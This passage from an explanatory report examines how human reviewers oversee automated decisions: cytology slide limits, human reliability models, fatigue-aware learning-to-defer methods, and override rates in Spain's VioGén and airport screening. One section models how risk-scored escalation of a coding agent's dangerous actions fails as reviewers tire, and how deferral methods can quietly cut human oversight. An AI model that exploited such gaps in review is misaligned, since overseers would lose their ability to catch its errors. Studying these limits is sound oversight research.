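The trial's speeds would have given weights of about 0.3 and 1.3. Faison calls the rounded-up weights simpler and safer. At 22%, they leave a good margin, because 138 slides would take only about five and a half hours at the trial's speeds.

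### How long a slide takes

The technologists need that margin because the timings behind the count rest on weak evidence. The 4.8 minutes is just a working day divided by the legal maximum number of slides, and that maximum came from expert opinion. Moriarty says the original numbers had no scientific backing.

The trial's daily speeds are also doubtful, because its researchers multiplied hourly rates by eight without allowing for breaks. Elsheikh and colleagues point out that the highest average, 230 slides a day, came from someone who screened for only four and a half hours a day.

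By later measurements, the 2010 count sets too high a limit when few slides need a full review. Researchers timed 11 technologists on 550 slides and found that a slide took 3 minutes on average without a full review and 5.6 minutes with one. The count allows 2.4 and 7.2 minutes. These differences nearly cancel out when 22% of slides need a full review, because a technologist working at the measured speeds could finish about 134 slides in eight hours, close to the limit of 138. When only 3% need one, the technologist could finish about 156, but the limit is 188.

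A federal study timed 102 technologists. Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, reports that the median time for a full review was consistent with 100 slides a day, but that using the 75th percentile instead could require changing the legal maximum.

A daily limit based on the median review time is probably too lenient, because a few slides take very long. If three slides take 3, 4.8 and 12 minutes, the median is 4.8 but the average is 6.6. A technologist given 4.8 minutes per slide would fall behind.

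Gutierrez proposed giving each technologist her own weights. The machine would start with the median times and update them based on her performance over the previous two to four weeks, possibly within a fixed range. This would suit slow, careful technologists. But if the updates depended on speed alone, a technologist who rushed would be allowed more slides, so the laboratory would also have to check what she missed.

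### What happens when technologists speed up

Elsheikh and colleagues asked three technologists to screen at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally about 15% faster still. Other staff rescreened every slide.

| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
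| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in missed slides, from 11 to 21, could have been due to chance. The fall in abnormal findings is also uncertain, because the paper gives two different totals of abnormal slides for the last phase. A total of 267 out of 3,107 gives a rate of 8.6%, which is a significant fall, but a total of 300 gives 9.7%, and that fall could be due to chance. The technologists also knew that someone would check their work, which may have made them less careful.

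Their interviews are better evidence of how they saved time. The researchers had told them there was no quota, but they set one for themselves, and two used a timer to keep up their pace. Their laboratory normally encouraged them to look just outside the marked fields, but they stopped doing so. They also ignored subtle signs that would usually have led to a full review. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

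Under the FDA's counting method, the screeners' unsafe workload in the last phase was within the legal limit. Their average day counted as about 83 slides, and the limit for the 6.7 hours they spent screening was 84. They stayed within it only because they had cut back on full reviews. If they had still given a quarter of the slides a full review, the same day would have counted as 89.

This happens because the count depends on how much review the technologist did, even if the slide needed more. If she dismisses a suspicious cell, the slide counts as 0.5 instead of 1.5, so she can review two more slides. The regulation relies on the 10% recheck to catch such dismissals.

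### Should the limit be lower?

In 2011, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's technologists average no more than 70 slides a day on the FDA's count. It also recommended that they screen Pap tests for at most seven hours a day, with proper breaks, and fully review at least 15% of slides, or twice the share that turn out abnormal if that is higher (Elsheikh, 2015).

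The minimum share of full reviews addresses the problem in the count, because a technologist could no longer make room for more slides by skipping nearly all the full reviews. She might fully review some normal slides unnecessarily, but that is a small drawback if the minimum stops her from dismissing doubtful ones.

Elsheikh also summarises a review of studies of the ThinPrep system that counted every slide as one. The machine helped technologists find more high-grade lesions, the abnormal cells most likely to become cancer, at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not above 103. If 20% of slides need a full review, an average of 70 a day on the FDA's count is 100 actual slides, which is within the range where the machine helped, but the federal maximum allows 142.

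Not everyone wants a lower limit. According to Bredt, some laboratory directors think 100 is too many for anyone, while others think some technologists do better at higher speeds because they get into a rhythm. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to a federal advisory committee, the consultant Gill (2012) argues that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the numbers isn't enough.

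Lower limits also require more staff. A laboratory with 1,000 slides a day, a fifth of which need a full review, needs seven technologists at the federal maximum and ten at the task force's average. The extra technologists may be hard to hire. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* lists staffing among the main constraints on these laboratories. Since March 2026, federal rules have also barred technologists from reviewing digital slides away from the main laboratory, according to CAP Today's *In support of remote cytology workflows*.

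### New York's plan to raise its limit

New York's limit is stricter than the federal one, but the state plans to relax it. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2021) set a maximum of 80 cervical slides a day. A laboratory director could raise this to 96 for a technologist with enough experience, documented accuracy and good test results. The state also required laboratories to assess technologists every three months, instead of every six, during their first year with a screening machine.

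The revision proposed in the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) would raise the maximum to 100 and remove the exception for 96. It would keep the personal limits and the three-month assessments. The Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards* page gave 4 September 2026 as the deadline for comments and still lists the February 2026 standards as current.

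State law already permits the change. It used to set the limit at 80 unless the health department decided otherwise, but *Clinical laboratories and cytotechnologists examining Pap smears* (New York State Senate, 2024) requires only that the department's limits be at least as strict as the federal ones.

New York counts only the hours a technologist spends examining slides, so her maximum for seven hours of screening would rise from 70 to 87 on the FDA's count. On the evidence above, this increase is hard to defend as a safety measure. At present, a technologist has to show that she is accurate before she can go above 80. Under the proposal, she could screen up to 100 unless her supervisor set a lower limit, which few supervisors seemed to do when Bredt made his estimate.

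The law also forbids laboratories to "require, authorize, encourage or permit" anyone to exceed the limit, but a manager can still praise everyone who reaches it. The federal ban on targets is meant to prevent this, but Elsheikh describes laboratories that set "productivity expectations" for each person and say that these aren't quotas.

### Easy slides and hard slides

A newer system shows the technologist a gallery of cell images chosen by AI. Its label, Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), counts each gallery review as half a slide and so allows up to 200 cases in an eight-hour day, or 2.4 minutes each. In *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening using the Genius Digital Diagnostics*, technologists averaged 3.8 minutes per case, which would allow about 126 cases in eight hours.

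Hologic timed 12 technologists, whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and found almost no relationship between speed and the share of abnormal cases they caught. But the faster technologists may have been more skilled, so this doesn't show that Irene could safely halve her own time. About 36% of the cases were also abnormal, compared with 7% in the ThinPrep trial, and people find targets more easily when targets are common.

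In the same data, review times varied widely from case to case. One technologist had a median of 104 seconds per case, but the slowest 5% of her cases took more than 644 seconds each. Interruptions may explain some of that time, since the technologists also had other work.

If Irene reviews 200 routine cases at 100 seconds each, she finishes in about five and a half hours. The next day, 20 of her 200 cases take ten minutes each and the rest still take 100 seconds, so she needs eight hours and 20 minutes. Both days count as 100 toward the legal limit, provided she never goes back to the glass slide. A personal limit doesn't solve this, because her supervisor sets it for months at a time and her cases change every day.

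Irene can legally stop at 150 cases on the hard day, because 200 is only a maximum. The rule works on such days only if her manager accepts the lower number. A laboratory could make that easier by planning for fewer cases than the maximum, so that a hard batch doesn't leave slides unread at the end of the day.

The benefits office could adapt this rule more easily than a fixed number of files. It could count a simple approval as 0.5 and a file with payslips as 1.5, based on how long its own careful reviewers take. It should assign the count from the file's contents before anyone opens it for review. Otherwise, a reviewer who skipped the payslips would get a lower count for that file and be assigned more files.

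## Mathematical models of a fallible reviewer

Counting a slide as 0.5 or 1.5 estimates how much work it takes, but not how likely Irene is to miss something on it. Nuclear engineers try to calculate a person's chance of error from the conditions of the work, so that they can estimate the risk of an accident. Computer scientists try to do the same so that software can choose which cases to send to a person.

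### SPAR-H: a base rate and eight multipliers

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely a person is to fail at a task. Researchers at a government laboratory in Idaho developed one method, SPAR-H, for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. They released it in 1995 and revised it in 1999 and 2005. An analyst starts with a base error probability, which is 0.01 for a diagnosis (working out what is wrong) and 0.001 for an action such as operating a switch. The analyst then rates eight conditions and multiplies the base probability by a factor for each.

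*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) lists the multipliers for diagnosis from the 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883. A normal condition always has a multiplier of 1.

| Condition | Worse than normal | Better than normal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate: 10; inadequate: certain failure | Extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
| Training and experience | Low: 10 | High: 0.5 |
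| Fitness for duty | Degraded: 5; unfit: certain failure | None |
| Stress | High: 2; extreme: 5 | None |
| Complexity | Moderate: 2; high: 5 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
| Written procedures | Poor: 5; incomplete: 20; missing: 50 | Organised by symptom: 0.5 |
| Controls and displays | Poor: 10; missing or misleading: 50 | Good: 0.5 |
| Work processes | Poor: 2 | Good: 0.8 |

The list covers time, competence and fatigue, but not automation bias. Its "work processes" condition includes plant culture and management, so an analyst could record George's problem there, though only by doubling the error probability.

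Suppose an operator has barely enough time, little training and too little sleep. The calculation is 0.01 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 5, which can't be a probability. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, the manual therefore uses a correction, in which *M* is the product of the multipliers:

probability of error = (base × M) ÷ (base × (M − 1) + 1)

Here *M* is 500, so the result is 5 ÷ 5.99, or about 0.83.

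The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. A base probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 500 gives odds of 500 to 99, or 500 errors in 599 attempts. The resulting probability stays below 1 however many problems the analyst adds.

Because the correction starts only at the third problem, adding a problem can lower the calculated probability of error. Barely adequate time and low training together give 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1. If the operator is also under high stress, *M* rises to 200, the correction applies and the probability falls to 0.67, as if stress made the operator more reliable. Applying the correction every time would give 0.50 without the stress and 0.67 with it, which makes more sense.

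### Where the multipliers come from

Many of SPAR-H's numbers come from THERP, an older and more laborious method whose handbook dates from 1983. THERP gives control-room staff a 0.1 chance of failing to diagnose a problem within 20 minutes, 0.01 within 30 minutes and 0.001 within an hour. SPAR-H treats 30 minutes as normal, so it rates 20 minutes "barely adequate" and applies a multiplier of 10.

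The other two multipliers in the example have weaker support. For low training, Boring and Blackman's comparison with the 2005 version shows a THERP multiplier of only 2. They attribute SPAR-H's values of 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action to expert judgment.

The developers found little evidence for distinguishing levels of impairment in an operator's fitness. The 1995 version used a multiplier of 25 for anyone whose fitness was in doubt. The 1999 revision treated an unfit operator as certain to fail and used a multiplier of 5 for one whose fitness was degraded. That multiplier was slightly more cautious than the figure in another method, HEART. The estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis by the same tired operator could therefore fall from 25% to 5% between versions.

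### Objections to multiplying

Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the conditions may overlap and that their effects may not multiply. If an operator is stressed because time is short, multiplying by 10 for time and 2 for stress counts part of the same problem twice. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) study this kind of overlap in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*. Multiplying could also understate the risk. An experienced operator may get through a rushed diagnosis by habit, but a novice can't, so haste and inexperience together could raise the risk by more than the product of their multipliers.

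The base error rate of 0.01 would be wrong for a benefits office even before the office applied any multipliers. It describes a control-room crew that has half an hour to diagnose a problem after an alarm, but no alarm sounds when a system misreads a payslip. The reviewer in the earlier example misses 20% of errors under ordinary conditions, which is twenty times the base rate.

SPAR-H's time ratings also fit reviewing badly. Elena needs five minutes for a file and has 86 seconds, which presumably counts as inadequate under SPAR-H, so it would predict that she misses every error. She would probably still catch some obvious ones. SPAR-H suits tasks that people either finish in time or don't, but a rushed reviewer always finishes, by checking each file less thoroughly.

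### What IDHEAS changes

The NRC now describes IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method, as its state of the art for all human reliability work. The NRC says it developed the method because analysts were applying human reliability analysis to situations that the older methods didn't cover, such as events that start outside the plant.

IDHEAS-ECA splits a task into five mental functions and asks how each could fail. This makes it easier to tell the report's imaginary reviewers apart:

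- Detection: Carla doesn't notice the wrong figure.
- Understanding: Ben sees the payment of back wages but doesn't know what it means.
- Decision-making: George realises that the refusal is probably wrong and approves it anyway.
- Action: a reviewer decides to overturn a refusal and clicks the wrong button.
- Coordination between teams: one office corrects a decision and another sends the old letter.

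The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method uses 20 influencing factors, compared with eight in SPAR-H, and adds most of their effects instead of multiplying them. With the example's multipliers of 10, 10 and 5, each factor would contribute only its excess over 1, so the total would be 1 + 9 + 9 + 4 = 23. A base rate of 0.01 would become 0.23 instead of 5. IDHEAS-ECA has its own base rates and weights, so this calculation illustrates only the arithmetic.

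Time also gets separate treatment. The NRC compares two uncertain quantities, the time a task needs and the time available, and calculates the chance that the first exceeds the second. It then combines this with the chance of a mental error:

probability of error = 1 − (1 − chance of mental error) × (1 − chance of running out of time)

Suppose reviewing a benefit file takes five minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. If the office allows seven minutes per file, the reviewer runs out of time on about 16% of files. If she also makes a mental error on 5%, one or both problems affect about 20% of files. If the office allowed only five minutes, she would run out of time on about half.

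The evidence behind IDHEAS-ECA is broader. The NRC collected data from plant simulators, real operations inside and outside the nuclear industry, and published experiments, though it still used some expert judgment. After building the method, the NRC also paid a government laboratory, PNNL, to evaluate the technical basis for how the method combines its factors.

### Learning to defer

An engineer usually applies human reliability analysis before anyone does the work. A machine-learning technique called learning to defer makes a similar estimate for each case as it arrives, and uses it to choose between the system's answer and a person's. In the standard version, which Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020, the system sends a case to the reviewer if:

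probability that the reviewer is right ≥ probability that the system's best answer is right

If the system's confidence in a refusal is 80% and Elena decides 85% of similar files correctly, the file goes to her. If its confidence is 90%, the system decides alone.

To train such a system, developers need past cases with both the correct answer and the reviewer's answer. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and adjust the system to minimise this quantity across all cases:

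loss = −log(probability given to the correct answer) − R × log(probability given to "defer")

*R* is 1 if the reviewer got the case right and 0 otherwise. The system lowers its loss by giving more probability to correct answers, and to deferring on cases the reviewer tends to get right.

Suppose that for one type of file, refusing is correct 70% of the time, approving is correct 30% of the time, and the reviewer is right 80% of the time. Mou and colleagues show that an ideally trained system scores each option by dividing its percentage by the total of all three, 180%. This gives 39% for refusing, 17% for approving and 44% for deferring. Deferring scores highest, so the system sends the file to the reviewer.

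Here the reviewer decides the case herself, while most reviewers in this report check the system's decision. Her accuracy doesn't depend on the system's answer, so the model doesn't account for automation bias. In the model, there is also nobody to review the cases that the system keeps.

The standard rule assumes that a reviewer's accuracy on a given type of case never changes. Suppose Elena judges 90% of such files correctly in the morning and 76% in the afternoon, or 83% on average, and the system's confidence in its answer is 80%. The standard rule sends her these files all day. A rule that accounted for the time of day would send them only in the morning and raise afternoon accuracy by four percentage points.

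But if the system were only 70% sure, Elena would be the better choice all day, and tracking her fatigue would change nothing. Mou and colleagues make the general point that a system benefits from tracking changes in a reviewer's performance only if she goes from being better than the system to being worse, or the reverse.

### When reviewers can take only a few cases

The standard rule also doesn't factor in how many files Elena can handle. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes DeCCaF, a method that accounts for each reviewer's capacity and the consequences of different mistakes. DeCCaF still assumes that each reviewer's error rates stay constant.

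An invented example shows why capacity changes the choice. Elena has time for one of three files.

| File | System's chance of error | Elena's chance of error | Harm if the decision is wrong | Expected harm avoided if Elena decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off grant | 40% | 10% | £50 | £15 |
| Housing payment | 15% | 5% | £1,000 | £100 |
| Self-employed claim | 45% | 40% | £1,000 | £50 |

Elena is more accurate than the system on all three, so the standard rule would send her all of them. If the office escalated only the case the system was least sure about, it would choose the self-employed claim, which Elena finds almost as hard as the system does. She helps most by taking the housing payment, even though the system is most confident about that one.

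With hundreds of files and several reviewers, software has to find the assignment with the lowest total expected harm that keeps each reviewer within their limit. The result is only as good as the error rates and estimates of harm the office enters. If Elena makes more mistakes on her 200th file than on her 20th, software that uses a fixed error rate will recommend too many files for her.

### FALCON: reviewers who warm up and then tire

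Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let the reviewer's accuracy depend on how many cases she has already handled. Their method, FALCON, uses a curve with two parts, in which *n* is the number of cases so far:

- warming up: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n at the peak)²
- tiring: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − n at the midpoint)))

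The midpoint is where the decline is half complete, and *k* sets how steep it is. One of their example curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. In a session of 100 cases, it gives these values:

| Cases handled | 0 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 96% | 83% | 73% | 70% |

Only cases that go to the reviewer count towards *n*. Each easy case the system sends her makes her slightly worse at later hard cases, so the system can't choose the best option one case at a time. Zhang and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, in which software tries sequences of choices and earns a reward for each correct final answer. The training also penalizes the system for sending the reviewer too many or too few cases. For example, if a deployer wants the system to decide about 40% of cases alone, the reviewer's share has to stay between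 55% and 65%.

The tests of FALCON used four collections of images, including everyday objects and samples of colon tissue, in sequences of 100 or 200. A simulated reviewer tired according to the curve, and her mistakes were wrong answers picked at random. The score was roughly the average accuracy over every division of work, from the reviewer doing everything to the system doing everything. FALCON beat the best of four earlier methods by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

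On the everyday objects, they also trained and tested each method on three particular patterns of fatigue.

| Simulated reviewer | Best earlier method | FALCON | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| Tires normally | 73.1 | 76.9 | 3.8 |
| Tires quickly | 67.4 | 72.4 | 5.0 |

The gain is small for a reviewer who hardly tires, as expected from the example of Elena's afternoon. The comparison also favours FALCON because the simulated reviewers tire according to the formula FALCON was built around, while the earlier methods assume that reviewers don't tire.

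To check the curve against real behaviour, Zhang and colleagues used a 1997 study of film mammograms in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best when the simulated reviewer followed that decline. But those radiologists showed no warm-up, and the English screening trial of 1.2 million women described earlier found no fall in cancer detection within a batch. The check shows that the method can handle one published curve, but it doesn't establish that reviewers usually follow that curve.

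The model leaves out recovery during a session, so a lunch break doesn't reduce the simulated reviewer's fatigue, although breaks helped Mackworth's volunteers. Every case adds the same amount of fatigue, whether it takes ten seconds or ten minutes, so 100 cases in two hours are as tiring as 100 in a day.

### Learning from the reviewer's recent results

Mou and colleagues' model uses the standard rule but replaces the reviewer's fixed accuracy with an estimate for the current moment, without assuming any particular curve. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, makes this estimate from the sequence of cases and whether the reviewer got her last checked case right.

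They compared it with an ordinary system that ignores time, in three kinds of test:

| Task | Simulated reviewer | Gain over the ordinary system |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in small pictures | Follows the accuracy of one of three real people | 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points |
| Finding problems on chest X-rays | Follows an exaggerated version of radiologists' working week | From 0.79 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |
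| Detecting hate speech | Follows one of three invented curves | 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points |

The picture test comes closest to how real people behave. Mou and colleagues also replayed the 200 answers that each of the three people had given, and the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. However, they had picked these three because their accuracy changed clearly, and only 0.7% of the people who had labelled the pictures showed a sharp decline in accuracy.

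One of the three chosen people dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch after 100 pictures and then recovered completely. FALCON's curve can't produce that pattern because it never rises after it falls. The person may have been distracted rather than tired, which would call for a different response.

The X-ray result is less informative about real radiologists. The weekly pattern comes from a study of how much senior staff changed trainees' draft reports, which isn't a direct measure of accuracy. When Mou and colleagues scaled the pattern to the range of accuracy of three real radiologists, the changes were too small to affect which cases the system should defer. They exaggerated the variation to tell the methods apart, and describe the result as a stress test. Based on their figures, a hospital whose radiologists' accuracy varied by a realistic amount might gain nothing from the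 model.

The reviewer's recent results also mattered less than the model's design suggests. When Mou and colleagues withheld them from the model in the picture test, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 percentage points. The model had already learned when in the session each person's performance usually declined. Recent results helped more when the simulated reviewer departed from her usual pattern, but the largest gain Mou and colleagues highlight was about 0.6 points.

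That is convenient for a benefits office, which rarely finds out quickly whether a reviewer was right. A claimant's appeal might reveal a mistake months later. If its reviewers become less accurate at predictable times, an office could get much of the benefit from a simple table of accuracy by hour.

Relying on recent results can also leave a reviewer stuck with a bad record. If Elena makes several mistakes and the system stops sending her files, it gets no new evidence of whether she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending such reviewers occasional cases to find out.

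### What happens to the cases a tired reviewer doesn't get

FALCON and Mou and colleagues' model both let the system decide more cases alone when the reviewer is tired. Mou and colleagues warn that this reduces human oversight if the system is making mistakes, and say that experts should still be able to override it. A fault that developed while the reviewer was tired could go unnoticed because the reviewer would be checking fewer cases.

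The response would also make a claimant's chance of human review depend on the time of day. Where the law requires a person to make the final decision, as Canada's directive does at its two highest impact levels, a department couldn't let the system decide instead.

A benefits office has better options that neither model includes. It can keep the file until the next morning or give it to someone who has just started work. Mou and colleagues suggest extending their model to several experts, so that each case goes to whoever is most reliable at the time. That would suit an office with staggered shifts if it had enough reviewers to avoid the long queues described earlier.

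### When sending more cases lets more errors through

Turan uses a simpler model to ask how many of a coding agent's actions a person should review. The simulation uses 125 actions, such as deleting files or deploying software. Of these, 83 count as dangerous, meaning someone should approve or block them before they run. Software gives each action a risk score, sends those above a threshold to a reviewer and lets the rest run.

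The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, then tires after *C* reviews:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C), but never above 1 or below 0.2

With *C* = 25, reliability is 100% up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions at which the least danger got through.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
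|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With *C* = 25, sending 80 of the 125 actions (64%) for review lets about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions through. Sending all 125 lets about 47 through, so the additional reviews make the agent less safe.

This happens because, under the formula, the reviewer's average reliability falls from about 65% over 80 reviews to about 49% over 125. The 80 riskiest-looking actions include most of the dangerous ones, so the other 45 are mostly harmless. Reviewing those 45 tires the reviewer and pushes some dangerous actions further back in the queue, where she is less likely to catch them.

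This advice depends on the reviewer getting tired. Turan also calculated the best policy for a reviewer who never tires, weighting a catastrophic miss 50 times as heavily as an unnecessary request. That policy was to send her almost every action, because the software was bad at telling safe actions from dangerous ones.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The harm comes from reviewing harmless actions before dangerous ones. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, the extra 45 reviews would come last and couldn't affect the first 80. Even an exhausted reviewer would catch a fifth of any dangerous actions among those 45. A coding agent that has to wait for each answer can't sort its requests this way, but a benefits office can sort a day's files each morning.

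A second reviewer would help more than a better threshold, so the model supports hiring more staff more strongly than it supports sending fewer requests. Suppose two reviewers with *C* = 25 share all 125 actions, and the dangerous ones are evenly spread. By Turan's formula, they would let about 23% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 42% for one reviewer at the best threshold. Three reviewers would let about 7% through.

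The steepness of the decline matters too. The table compares three curves, although they don't all measure the same thing.

| Curve | At the start | After 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Turan, assumed, with C = 25 | 100% | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, assumed, first example | 90% | 70% |
| Radiologists reading mammograms on film | 78% | 66% |

If Turan's reviewer declined as gently as the radiologists, the result would probably reverse, and sending every action for review would be slightly safer. Suppose the reviewer's detection rate fell in a straight line from 78% to 66% and kept falling at the same rate, and 75 of the 83 dangerous actions were among the first 80. Reviewing 80 actions would then let about 34% of the dangerous actions through, while reviewing all 125 would let about 30% through. More escalation therefore reduces safety only if reviewers decline steeply enough to outweigh the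 benefit of seeing more dangerous actions.

Turan acknowledges that the shape of the decline is an assumption and that a real reviewer makes mistakes even when fresh. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The simulated reviewer also never blocks a safe action, so the model can't measure the harm from false alarms.

Which actions count as dangerous is also open to dispute. Turan labelled all 125 actions alone, then had a language model label them in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious one called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. The 42% and 57% figures also count every dangerous action equally, although Turan rates the worst kind as ten times as serious as the others, so a policy that let fewer dangerous actions through could still do more harm if it missed the worst ones.

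### What it would take to fit the curves to real people

The reported gains from FALCON, Mou and colleagues' model and Turan's software all come from tests with simulated reviewers. The replayed picture labels came from real people who had labelled the pictures for another purpose and never received cases from the system. All three papers call for studies with real reviewers.

A benefits office that wanted its own curve would need to record, for each file:

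- the reviewer's answer, and the correct answer from an independent check
- when she opened and closed the file, and when she last took a break
- how many files she had already reviewed, and how long she had been awake
- whether she saw the system's answer before deciding.

As with the parole data described earlier, the order of the files would have to be random. The office would also have to vary the workload deliberately, because files reviewed and hours worked rise together on an ordinary day, so nobody can tell which one causes the mistakes. If a reviewer handled 100 files by 4 p.m. on some days and 200 on others, the office could compare her accuracy at the same hour.

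Even a simple question takes a lot of data. Suppose the office wants to know whether reviewers catch 80% of the system's wrong decisions in the morning but only 70% in the afternoon. It needs about 290 wrong decisions from each half of the day to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Its four reviewers together see 30 wrong decisions a day, so the study would take about four weeks. The same study of Elena alone would take nearly four months, and the provider might update the system before it ended.

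Finding the wrong decisions is harder still. Carefully checking all 1,000 daily files at five minutes each would take 14 extra reviewers, and an office with that many wouldn't need to rush Elena. Planting some known errors among the real files would be much cheaper.

Combining all the reviewers' results would produce a curve sooner, but it could hide which of them need help. If three reviewers stay at 80% all day and David falls from 80% to 40%, the average falls only to 70%. A system that used the average would send David too many files in the afternoon and the other three too few.

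## How to test whether reviewers catch errors

Counting how often reviewers overrule a system is a poor way to test whether they catch errors, as Spain's experience with a police risk tool called VioGén shows. An office will probably still start with that count because its software already records it.

### VioGén and the 95% figure

When a woman reports violence by her partner or former partner, Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. In the version that *The New York Times* investigated, an officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man had used a weapon. The estimated risk determines how much protection she gets, from occasional phone calls to a round-the-clock guard. Police can overrule the software, but officials said officers accept its estimate about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe then her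 husband killed her*, The New York Times, 2024).

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) argues from the same 95% figure that officers are delegating the decision to the software. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) also treats their trust in the scores as automation bias. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, by VioGén's developers, presents the figure as a high level of agreement between the officers and a well-tested tool. Both Eticas and the developers took the figure from a 2014 publication, so either the rate hardly changed in the next ten years or people kept repeating an old number.

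Suppose officers assess 1,000 women and raise the risk level for 50 of them. Two very different police forces could produce that 95% acceptance rate:

| | Good tool, careful officers | Poor tool, officers who raise 50 levels at random |
|---|---|---|
| Levels that are too low | 50 | 200 |
| Too-low levels that officers raise | 45 | 10 |
| Levels that officers raise unnecessarily | 5 | 40 |
| Women left with too low a level | 5 | 190 |

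To tell the two forces apart, someone has to know how many of the software's levels were too low and which of those the officers raised.

Later attacks give only a rough idea of the first number. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, 14% of women rated at low risk and 8% of those rated at negligible risk reported further harm. Those aren't error rates, because some women whose risk really is low will still suffer another attack. At the higher risk levels, police protection may prevent an attack that the software predicted, and then nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. The developers acknowledge this problem.

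The homicide figures are just as hard to interpret. The New York Times found that of 98 women later killed by partners or former partners, 55 had scored negligible or low risk. But about 83% of active cases were at those levels in 2024. If that share was similar in earlier years, the homicide rate was nearly four times as high among women at the higher levels, even though they had more protection. The tool therefore seems to detect some of the danger. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* quotes the criminologist Juanjo Medina as calling it "among the best things available". None of this shows whether a careful officer could have spotted the danger in the 55 cases.

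The override rate also misses corrections that officers make by changing answers on the form, which they fill in themselves. Under the current police protocol, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), they can redo the first assessment for up to 72 hours as they learn more. If an officer hears about a knife from a neighbour and corrects the level by changing an answer, that doesn't count as an override.

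The same protocol lets officers raise a level but not lower it, so they can't correct an overestimate. Each level comes with compulsory protection measures, so raising a level gives the police more work. A police union told the newspaper that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. An officer with that caseload has a reason to accept a low score even without trusting the software.

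Specialists could reassess a random sample of cases, including those where the officer accepted the score, without seeing the score or the officer's decision. Officers could also record their own view before they see the software's, as the researcher Ujué Agudo suggested to the newspaper. If their own levels matched the software's in 70% of cases and they then accepted 95%, they would be replacing their own level with the software's in about a quarter of all cases. The specialists' sample would show whether they were right to make those changes.

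Spain has since changed the tool. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the new version can't label a woman as facing no risk and requires more information about her. These changes may make the scores more accurate, but they don't test whether officers catch inaccurate ones.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports can measure directly how often screeners detect threats because they plant some of the threats themselves. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how Threat Image Projection worked at one European airport. The software projected one of about 1,000 stored images of guns, knives, bombs and other items at a random position onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The target was 2.9% of bags, within the usual range of 1% to 4%.

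A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without the added image, since the bag could still contain a real threat. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a screener who doesn't respond to an added image in time gets a message about the miss.

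Screeners at the airport knew about the tests, but not which bags would contain one. The EU requires extra training for anyone who scores below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

To find out whether the scores reflect real ability, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of projected images looked unrealistic, which may make them easier to spot. An airport can use the scores to compare screeners, but shouldn't assume that someone who scores 90% would catch 90% of real prohibited items.

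The scores also leave out false alarms. Buser (2023) points out in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that two people with the same ability can have different detection rates if one is more willing to report a threat. A benefits office could avoid this problem by planting some files it knows are correct along with the incorrect ones.

### How far to trust one person's score

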